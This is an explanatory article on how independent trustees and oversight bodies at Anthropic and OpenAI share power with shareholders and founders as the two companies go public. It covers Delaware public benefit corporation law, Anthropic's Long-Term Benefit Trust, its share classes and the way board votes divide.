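# External trustees and independent oversight boards at frontier AI companies going public

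## Directors, shareholders and what a stock market listing changes

A few of the companies that build the most capable AI systems give some power over the business to people who neither manage it nor invest in it. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, five trustees elect most of the directors. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the commercial company. Both companies adopted these arrangements when they had only private investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI plans to do the same.

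Suppose a company has finished training a new model that customers would pay a great deal for, and a rival will have something similar in a few months. The company's safety team reports that the model might give real help to someone planning an attack on a power grid, though the team's tests are inconclusive. The shareholders choose the board of directors, which makes the final decision on whether to sell the model, wait or shelve it. If the board waits, shareholders lose money and perhaps the lead over the rival, but if it sells and the warning was right, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares.

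### How shareholders control a board

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware companies, like most large American companies, so Delaware's *General Corporation Law* sets the basic rules. A board of directors manages the company or oversees those who do. It picks the chief executive, who hires everyone else. Shareholders elect the board, normally once a year, and vote on a short list of large matters such as mergers, but not on whether to release a product.

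Under the Delaware Code's rules on meetings, each share carries one vote and the candidates with the most votes win the board seats, unless the company chooses otherwise. A shareholder with 51 of 100 votes can therefore fill every board seat.

A company can choose otherwise in its charter, the founding document known in Delaware as the certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Code lets the charter divide shares into classes with full, limited or no voting rights. The charter can also reserve particular board seats for one class to fill. A majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without cause, but if one class elected the director, only that class can remove him or her without cause. Founders have long used these freedoms to keep control. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap both hold shares with extra votes, which protect founders from shareholder pressure,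 as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. The same freedoms allow a company to give board seats to someone with no money in it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), for example, holds a share that pays nothing and elects four directors.

Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, compares the charter to a constitution. The board must propose any change and the holders of a majority of the shares must approve it, so neither side can change the charter alone. If a class of shares has a separate vote on the change, the Delaware Code also requires a majority of that class. A right in the charter is therefore harder to remove than a company policy, which a new board can drop at its first meeting.

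Directors also owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with care and loyalty toward the company and its shareholders. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may weigh other people's interests only so far as that advances the shareholders' financial interests, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The board with the risky model could still shelve it on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, and courts rarely second-guess an honest business judgment. But an ordinary board cannot comfortably record in its minutes that the release would be good for shareholders and that it is refusing anyway for the public's sake.

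### What a public benefit corporation permits

Delaware created a legal form for such boards in 2013, the public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. Under the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter (the balancing duty). Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade on public markets or plan to.

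The statute assigns no weights to the three interests. A director meets the duty by making a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director's decision interested. So a PBC's board may hold back the risky model at a known cost to shareholders. It has the same legal protection if it reads the safety team's report, discusses it properly and releases the model.

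The first court ruling on the duties of PBC directors came only on 29 July 2026, and it confirmed how much latitude they have. A private PBC short of money had accepted financing from two existing investors that would raise their holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent, and other shareholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, 2026). In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a rule named after the 1986 case *Revlon*. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook found that rule inconsistent with the balancing duty (Law360, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, 2026) and dismissed the claims. Because the plaintiffs' complaint was about money, it remains open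 how a court would treat a board that gave up revenue for the sake of outsiders.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form gives the public very little power to hold directors to account. Under the statute, a director owes no duty to any person because of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue directors for balancing shareholder and public interests badly, so residents of a city whose power grid went down could not. The board must report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it can keep the report private unless the charter or bylaws require publication. Leaving the form has also become easier. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware dropped the special supermajority vote that a company once needed to convert into or out of a PBC.

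Anthropic drew the same conclusion in 2023, when it introduced the Trust. It noted that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. It called the question of whether directors may put anyone else first "the subject of a rich debate", but said every accountability mechanism pushed them toward shareholders' financial interests. PBC status allowed directors to weigh the public's interests but gave them no incentive to do so.

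### What a listing adds

A private company's shareholders are usually funds, business partners and staff. They cannot easily sell their shares, and many negotiated their own terms. An initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the general public, brings in different kinds of owners and new legal duties.

The company begins by filing a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. The statement describes the business, its finances, its risks and who controls it, and the company cannot sell shares in the offering until the statement takes effect. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, but federal securities law lets buyers sue the company, and often its directors and the banks that sell the shares, if material information is false or missing.

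This liability makes a registration statement a more reliable description of the trustees' powers than a blog post, because errors are expensive. It can also make a company with a safety mission less frank. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, read Anthropic's filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company was playing down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. This is one reader's judgment, but the liability clearly gives companies an incentive to be cautious in what they write.

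The new owners are many and scattered. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and index funds may in time spread the shares through ordinary Americans' retirement plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Such owners mostly vote by proxy, authorizing someone else to cast their votes. Federal law requires the company to send them a proxy statement with the information they need before each meeting (Open Casebook, *DGCL Sec. 212*). For most of them, though, selling is a more practical response than voting. When enough owners sell, the share price falls, which makes staff with shares poorer and makes it harder for the company to raise money.

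Quarterly results give shareholders regular occasions to sell. Anthropic had an early experience of this in October 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, about 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz estimated that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, still implied a fall of about 4 percent in the company's value. A board that held back a profitable model could expect the lost revenue to show in the next quarterly results. Analysts also set price targets. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that on the first day of trading, the investment bank Needham recommended the shares with a target of $150, and employees could sell a tenth of their holdings.

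Activist investors buy a stake in a company to press for changes in its strategy or management. In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, a subsidiary of the consumer goods company Unilever, announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Unilever's shares fell 8 percent in the first week, seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings, and activist investors intervened. It is hard to establish how much of the fall came from that decision. Still, an oversight board's decision about an AI company's main model could affect the share price more, because that model is nearly the company's whole business, while Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever.

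A listed company may also face a takeover bid, in which a buyer offers shareholders more than the market price. After the July 2026 ruling, a PBC's directors need not treat the highest price as decisive. Shares with extra votes give stronger protection against both bidders and activists because neither can outvote the controlling holder, but they don't keep the share price from falling.

This kind of pressure can start before a listing. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made a reasonable valuation hard to get, it "wouldn't surprise" him to see the company ask state attorneys general to modify the terms they agreed in October 2025.

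### Outside bodies and four questions to ask of them

Companies have set up three kinds of outside body to speak for a mission, and they would deal with the risky model very differently.

A body that elects directors, such as Anthropic's Trust, would have no vote on whether to release a model. It influences the board because directors know who appointed them and who can remove them. That influence extends to everything the board does, but it works slowly, and the company can release a model before the trustees have replaced any directors.

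A body with a veto can block a release directly. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has this power over safety matters. The Foundation also appoints every director of the commercial company. A veto is quick but narrow, and it is useless if the committee learns of the danger after the launch.

An advisory board can study the model and recommend delay, but the company can go ahead anyway. The company risks only embarrassment if the board's members speak out or resign.

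Names are a poor guide to which powers a body really has. "Trust", "council" and "oversight board" can describe almost anything. Four questions do better:

- Who appoints it? Members who owe their seats to the chief executive are less likely to oppose the chief executive.
- What does it see? Trustees who never receive the safety team's report do not know that there is a decision to contest.
- What can it stop? The answer may be a release, the appointment of a director or nothing.
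- Who can abolish it? Any route by which others can change, suspend or end the body's power without its consent is an override, and a body that expects an override may give way before anyone uses it.

A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. For example, a committee with an absolute veto but no information has no basis for rejecting anything.

### The case for trustees, and the first objection

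Anthropic's 2023 argument for the Trust starts from externalities, the harms and benefits that a deal between two parties creates for people who never agreed to it, such as pollution from a factory. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what they pay and receive, but the general public has no contract with it and nothing to bargain with. Anthropic reasoned that standard corporate governance rules serve outsiders worse as a business's externalities grow. It thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before, ranging from threats to national security to great gains in health. Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, it argued, but had not caught up with AI.

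Anthropic wanted trustees for extreme events. It did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly aligned. Trustees could, for instance, make sure that the company's leaders had reason to check a future model for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, add that the founders believed a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, Anthropic needs investors and therefore also needs a counterweight to their influence.

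All of this comes from the company and the lawyers who designed the Trust for it, but the economics is conventional and supports having some outside check. It supports trustees in particular less firmly, since regulators could do the same work, and the point about missing laws weakens as legislatures pass such laws. The best argument for trustees is that a company can appoint them without waiting for a law and can show them things a regulator may never see.

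The obvious objection is that the public does not elect the trustees either. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and the trustees have chosen their successors. In a 2026 paper, Fried and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate at Harvard, warned of what they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk": people with power over a company but no stake in it may harm investors and defeat their own mission too. Fried told Gioino that the directors at Ben & Jerry's could do as they liked to Unilever and that "they couldn't easily be removed".

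The Trust's designers did include some checks on the trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their four colleagues regularly decide whether to reappoint them, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new appointments. Reappointment by colleagues is a weak check. A stronger one is what Morley and colleagues call the "failsafe", which lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried thinks this makes Anthropic's arrangement workable, because he expects trustees to back off when investors strongly object.

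But trustees who back off when investors strongly object would probably also back off over a model that was both dangerous and very profitable, which is the decision Anthropic wanted them for. Any power to dismiss trustees makes them more accountable to whoever holds it, but less able to resist that party. A great deal therefore depends on how large a majority an override needs and who has the votes. There is little experience to draw on, since Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever tried such an arrangement, and Fried concedes that Anthropic's is untested.

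### The two listings

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. A confidential submission lets the regulator review a draft before investors and competitors can read it. Anthropic released the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October, and stated on the cover that it had "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier IPO, including the $75 billion that the rocket company SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price was $83 a share. The first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in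 record Nasdaq debut*). The price closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), about 13 percent below the first trade.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, about a week after Anthropic. Business Today reported the filing on 9 June in *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI named the heads of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and the commercial company. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for public investors. In September OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed to the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). He told Fortune that the company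 would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Investor demand may also have affected the timetable since then. On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after weak interest in its September plan to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more. It also reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027.

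## How Anthropic's Trust came to elect most of the board

To give outsiders a say over its board, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first large round of investment in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic said that year that it had used the time to look for weaknesses in the design and search for suitable members. The Trust replaced the committee when the company closed its Series C funding round, also in 2023.

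### One share, held for a purpose

In a trust, people called trustees hold property that they must use for the sake of someone or something else. A family trust has named beneficiaries, such as children, who can go to court if the trustees misuse the money. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, a form that a Delaware statute permits, and it has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. According to Morley and colleagues, this aim mirrors the company's own, and the trustees must use their powers so that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of people its conduct affects. Because there are no beneficiaries to go to court, the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets the Trust's rules, names others who may enforce it.

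The Trust's property is Anthropic stock of a class the company created, Class T, which only the Trust holds and which carries the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. In 2023 the Class T shares also carried a very small financial claim, but they no longer do. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, gives the class no economic rights and no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The Trust once held 1,000 Class T shares. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a charter change in September 2026 merged them into one, which made no practical difference because the rights belong to the class.

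Five voting trustees decide how to use the share. A sixth, the administrative trustee, is a Delaware trust institution whose narrow job is to keep the arrangement under Delaware's law and courts.

### Why a trust

The aims set out in Anthropic's 2023 statement and its lawyers' account explain much of why it chose the Trust over a foundation or a founders' veto, though neither document compares these options. Anthropic wanted oversight by people with no financial interest in the company. Founders own stock, so a founders' veto would have left the decision to hold back a profitable model with people who would lose a lot of money by making it. The veto would also have needed a new holder once the founders left.

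Anthropic also wanted the Trust to stay out of ordinary business. Electing directors lets the Trust leave individual decisions to the board, whereas a veto would require it to consider them. Anthropic's description of the Trust as "a different kind of stockholder" is accurate, since the Trust chooses and dismisses directors as shareholders do but has no money at stake.

A foundation could have held the same share, and OpenAI's Foundation does appoint directors. But a foundation usually has its own staff and assets, and if those assets are mostly shares in the company it oversees, it has a financial interest in that company. A trust needs little more than a few trustees, a contract and something to hold. It was probably also easier to revise, which mattered to a company that called its design an experiment. The drawback is secrecy, since American charities file public returns each year but,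 as loops points out, the Trust doesn't have to file anything publicly.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, and finally three. Each step would come after a set time or once Anthropic had raised a set amount of money, and Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any case, by 2027. Anthropic said it went slowly because it wanted a chance to correct an untried structure, and because it thought a young company works best with few parties to consult, while a mature one affects more outsiders and needs more checks. Series C and later investors did not have to wait in the same way, because Anthropic created a board seat for a director they would elect when it created the Class T shares.

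The Trust could elect a director starting in 2023, but it left the seat empty for about a year. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, joined the board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025.

By then Anthropic had long passed at least one of the funding milestones. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of charter documents obtained from the State of Delaware, quotes a clause that runs from the date the board determines that the company has raised $6 billion in total. A reader commented below the analysis that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024. The Trust was therefore probably entitled to more seats well before the 2027 deadline, although the exact date depends on when the board made its determination. But at the end of 2025, the Trust had chosen only two of the directors.

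Since February 2026, the Trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. On a five-seat board, a Trust majority would have left only two seats for the other shareholders, who already had three directors: Dario and Daniela Amodei, whom the common shareholders elected, and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, whom investors with preferred shares elected. With the larger board, the Trust could elect a majority without any of the three having to leave.

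The Trust's other two directors are Christopher Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment did not mention the Trust, and loops worked out by elimination that the Trust had elected him. Kreps resigned in May 2026, so all four of the Trust's seats could have been full for at most about three months. One board seat was still vacant in late October, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch coverage.

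This vacancy ended the Trust's majority among the sitting directors, leaving three it had chosen and three it had not. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided any vote on which the two groups disagreed from May until at least late October. The prospectus describes the Trust's directors as "a majority of the authorized members" of the board, which allows for this because authorized seats include empty ones.

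The board may never have split along those lines. Good candidates with no conflicts of interest are also hard to find, and Anthropic's search for the first trustees took a year. Still, only the Trust could fill the seat, and it had not done so as the largest IPO in history approached.

### How trustees are chosen and paid

The trustees choose their own successors, which Morley and colleagues compare to how a nonprofit hospital's directors fill seats on their board. By late October 2026, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained from the original group of trustees, and one of the five seats was vacant. The physicist Christopher Stubbs had joined very recently. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported his appointment five days before Anthropic published its registration statement.

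According to Zinner's summary of the final prospectus, the trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after giving advance notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. The committee can then object but has no vote, so the company cannot formally use this process to keep anyone off the Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

Short terms and majority voting let the trustees change the Trust's membership quickly. In principle, three trustees who agree could decline to renew the other two and choose their replacements within a year. This helps if a trustee turns out to be idle or has a conflict of interest, but it also means that anyone who wins over three trustees may soon have the support of all five.

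The prospectus describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They receive no shares in Anthropic, but they are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Their pay does not rise with the share price, so a trustee who helps delay a profitable model loses nothing directly. But some trustees would be sorry to lose that much money, and trustees need their colleagues' support every year to keep receiving it.

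The requirement covers the trustees but not necessarily the directors they elect. Companies often pay directors in shares, as Anthropic noted in 2023 when explaining why boards tend to favor shareholders. A director the Trust elects could therefore have a personal stake in the share price, which trustees are not allowed to have.

### Notice, consultation and the power to block

In October 2026 Theo Francis of The Wall Street Journal described the Trust as an opaque body that could fill the board and block important decisions. The Swiss magazine Bilanz published his report in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). A power to block decisions would make the Trust far more powerful than a body that only elects directors. What Anthropic and readers of its charter have disclosed does not support the claim that it has this power, at least if "block" means that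 the trustees themselves can forbid something.

The charter gives the Trust a right to advance notice of certain actions, which Morley and colleagues describe as key board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organization. Two examples from the 2026 charter, according to loops, are the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Both would be hard to undo, because a rival or government that received a copy of a model could keep it, and a buyer with most of the shares would have a large say in the company's future.

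Launching a new model for customers is presumably not a transfer, because customers who use Claude through Anthropic's servers never receive the model itself. Unless another item on the list covers launches, Anthropic could release the model that worried its safety team without giving the Trust formal notice.

In 2023 Anthropic called these rights "protective provisions", which may have led people to think they included a veto. In start-up finance, the term usually refers to a list of things a company cannot do without the consent of a class of shareholders, but Anthropic described only a right to receive notice.

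Duties to consult fall mostly on the trustees, who must consult the company on certain key matters, including the appointment of new trustees. Neither the company's 2023 statement nor the lawyers' account mentions a general duty for Anthropic to consult the Trust before it acts.

According to loops, the charter in force before the listing required the Trust's consent to convert its Class T stock into ordinary stock. This protects the Trust's position, but others could still change or abolish it in some other ways. The consent right also gives the trustees no say over models or business strategy.

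An unpublished contract could still give the Trust a veto over the company's main decisions. When loops wrote in early October, Anthropic had not published the Trust Agreement or a separate Voting Agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party, and loops noted that the Voting Agreement might even bind the Trust to appoint directors in certain ways. However, a veto would matter a great deal to anyone buying Anthropic's shares. The prospectus cover, which summarizes the Trust's authority for those buyers, mentions the election and removal of directors and says that Class T stock has no other vote on general shareholder matters.

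The Journal's phrase most likely means that the Trust can block decisions through the board. If the trustees learn of a plan they oppose, directors they have elected can vote it down, and the trustees can replace directors who refuse. That power is real, but it depends on early warning, directors who agree, and time to find new ones. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, complained that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Disclosures since then show that the Trust can elect directors whom stockholders dislike, but not that it can do more without the board.

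### The seat that needs a second approval

Even the Trust's power over directors has an exception. The prospectus says that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. One of the four seats, held by what Anthropic calls the "designated" director, helps explain the qualifier. 凤凰网 reports that if the Trust nominates someone for this seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the choice and put it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove the designated director without cause, meaning without alleging misconduct.

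The employees probably vote through Class E, another special class of shares. Anthropic planned to issue these shares to all employees except the co-founders. They would have no economic value and would carry a vote only on "certain limited matters".

The Trust's majority depends on this one seat, because the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven. Suppose they come to believe that the designated director is too willing to release dangerous models, and they try to remove him. If the committee refuses and the employees side with it, he stays. If he then votes with the three directors whom the Trust does not elect, they win four to three. Mowshowitz concluded more broadly from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

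How often this would happen depends on who sits on the committee. Directors elected by the Trust may serve on it, and a committee they dominate would have little reason to obstruct the trustees. The check matters most when the trustees have fallen out with the directors they elected, which is also when the trustees would most want to use their power of removal.

There is a reasonable case for the check. It prevents a few trustees from taking over the board against the wishes of both a board committee and the staff, which reduces the "Ben & Jerry's risk" that Fried and Reiter described. Employees also know more about the company's models than almost any outsider. But many own Anthropic shares, so a vote on a director who wants to delay a valuable model would also affect their own wealth. Employees have already played a large part in one fight over control of an AI company. OpenAI's board dismissed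 Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

### Choosing directors and commanding them

The trustees cannot give Anthropic's board orders, although newspapers often say that the Trust controls it. Directors chosen by the Trust have the same legal duties to the company as any other directors, including the balancing duty. They may listen to the trustees and agree with them, but they fail in their duty if they vote as the trustees wish without forming their own judgment. The same is true of a director chosen by a venture fund who simply does what the fund wants.

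The trustees, by contrast, are bound by the purpose of the Trust. Since that purpose mirrors the company's, the trustees and directors should usually want similar things, but they can still interpret the same evidence differently. If tests on a risky model are inconclusive, the trustees might think a delay is clearly right while the directors they elected think the risk is small and waiting has serious drawbacks. In that case, the directors' view prevails. Anthropic intended this. It expected the board to make the important decisions, with a majority of directors accountable "to the Trust as well as to stockholders".

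The trustees therefore have to rely on persuasion and the prospect of removing directors. They can try to persuade because they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, The Information reports. Removing directors is clumsier, since doing so after they vote for a release would be too late to stop it.

The trustees could dismiss directors before the vote, but this is risky because each dismissal leaves them one vote short until they fill the seat. If they removed two of their four directors the day before a decision and had no replacements ready, they would have two directors left against the three they did not choose. To use the power in an emergency, they would need suitable people who were willing to join the board at once. But they took about a year to fill their first seat, and they left Kreps's seat empty for at least five months.

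## How votes are divided after Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shareholders elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose, and they vote on mergers and changes to the charter. Just before the listing, Anthropic issued its seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote, so public investors cannot win any of these votes if the founders vote together against them.

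### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class A and Class N have identical financial rights, while Classes E, F and T have none. The final prospectus of 19 November kept the division of votes described in October.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Financial rights | Transfer and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
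| A | Public investors, founders, staff and others | One per share; 49.9% of the general vote in total | Full | Trades on Nasdaq; no expiry |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees lose it if they join a rival |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
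| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Full | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer; no expiry |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None | No expiry date |

The rule on employees who leave for a rival comes from the contracts that Anthropic published with its October filing. Rijo (2026) examined each contract in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Class E votes count in only a few disputes, including any attempt to abolish the Trust.

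Anthropic also placed 846.8 million Class N shares in its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, but they give the people who run the fund no general vote.

### How one share outvotes all the others

Founders who want to keep control usually hold stock with extra votes, often ten per share. They lose voting power as they sell or give away shares. Anthropic's seven founders hold 12.6 percent of the company, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. That would leave them with about 2.5 percent in total. If their shares carried ten votes each and all other shares carried one, the founders would have about 59 percent of the votes today and about 20 percent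 after the donations.

The Class F share avoids this problem because its number of votes changes with the number of Class A shares. If there are a billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 1.004 billion, since 50.1 divided by 49.9 is about 1.004. If Anthropic sells another billion Class A shares, the Class F share carries about 2.008 billion votes and the founders still have 50.1 percent. Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say in how the group votes.

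Suppose some investors propose that Anthropic publish a yearly account of its dealings with the Trust. If every Class A holder votes for the proposal and Founder LLC votes against it, it gets 49.9 percent of the vote and fails by 0.2 percentage points. A proposal that the founders support and every Class A holder opposes passes by the same margin if it needs only a majority of the general vote. In its October filing, Anthropic warned buyers that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

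The founders' real margin is wider because they also own Class A shares. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6 percent of the company, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion. Of these, Amazon and Google hold 3.7 billion without votes. The founders' 1.67 billion shares are therefore at least 17 percent of Class A, which gives them almost 9 percentage points of the general vote. If they vote all their shares together, they have about 59 percent. Rijo found that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

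A majority of Founder LLC's members, at least four of the seven, decides how to vote the Class F share, so no single founder controls it. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Reuters, in Ya Libnan, 2026) contrasts this with SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the seven members as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

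If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the split among Class A votes. With seven members, this could happen if three are in favor, three are against and one abstains. Suppose that every Class A share then votes, 60 percent for a proposal and 40 percent against:

- Class A contributes 29.94 points for and 19.96 against.
- Class F contributes 30.06 points for and 20.04 against.
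- The proposal passes by 60 percent to 40.

The result is the same as if the Class F share did not exist. If the founders seriously disagreed, the Class A holders would therefore decide, although the founders' own Class A shares could still determine the outcome of a close vote.

### Four directors against three

The Trust still fills four board seats, but the listing changed who fills the other three. Investors with preferred shares used to elect one of those three directors on their own. Shareholders now elect all three in the general vote, in which the founders hold a majority. Reuters reported from a draft of the filing that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person, still unnamed, would hold the three seats.

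Each director has one vote on the board, and the Class F share has no role there. In the earlier example, a model might help someone attack a power grid. If the four directors elected by the Trust want to wait and the three elected by the founders want to release it, the board waits, by four votes to three. The founders cannot take the question to shareholders, because shareholders do not vote on product releases. But if one of the Trust's directors is persuaded to support release, the vote is four to three in favor, so a decision to wait needs all four of the Trust's directors.

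Popular AI warns against adding the founders' 50.1 percent to the Trust's share of the board. The two apply to different decisions, though some decisions need both. For example, the Trust's four directors can block a charter change at the board if they are united, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote.

Because the board picks the chief executive, the Trust's four directors could remove Dario Amodei from the job even if the other three objected. The founders could still keep him on the board. He might also keep his vote in Founder LLC. Reuters reported that members can lose their places if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", and a dismissal over strategy might not count as any of these.

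Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders would largely run Anthropic indefinitely through their Class F share. That forecast is plausible, but the share is only part of the reason. The founders run Anthropic day to day because they are its executives, and they remain executives only as long as a majority of the board wants them to.

### A controlled company

Nasdaq normally requires a majority of a listed company's directors to be independent of its management. It also expects independent directors to oversee board nominations and executive pay. A company is exempt from these rules if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Such a "controlled company" must still have an independent audit committee.

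According to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the Trust's power over the board. The company has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the Nominating and Governance Committee.

The Trust's voting power has qualified Anthropic for an exemption that allows one of its top executives to sit on the committee that can contest the Trust's choice of "designated" director.

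The practical effect depends on who else is on the committee. One executive cannot outvote several independent members, and she may know better than they do which skills the board lacks. But if the trustees wanted a director who would be tougher on management, a member of management would help judge the candidate.

### When the founders leave

Founder control has no fixed end date. Five of the seven founders must leave Founder LLC to bring their number below three, and the Class F share ends only after the number has stayed below three for 90 days. The draft that Reuters saw also counted the founders' "successors", which may allow replacements to keep the share in effect for longer.

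Until then, each departure leaves fewer founders controlling the same 50.1 percent. A majority is four of seven founders, three of five, or two of three, so just before the share expires, two founders could decide every general vote. A group of six or four could also split evenly, which would make the Class A holders more likely to decide the outcome.

Once the Class F share is gone, Class A has the entire general vote and elects the three directors that the founders used to choose. Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. With seven directors, the groups might have two, two and three members, and only one group would face election each year.

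A staggered board slows down anyone who buys control. If a hostile buyer acquired every Class A share and the three seats came up in different years, the buyer would need three annual meetings to elect all three directors. The Trust would still have four. Removing directors early would also be difficult, because Delaware's default rule for staggered boards allows removal only for cause.

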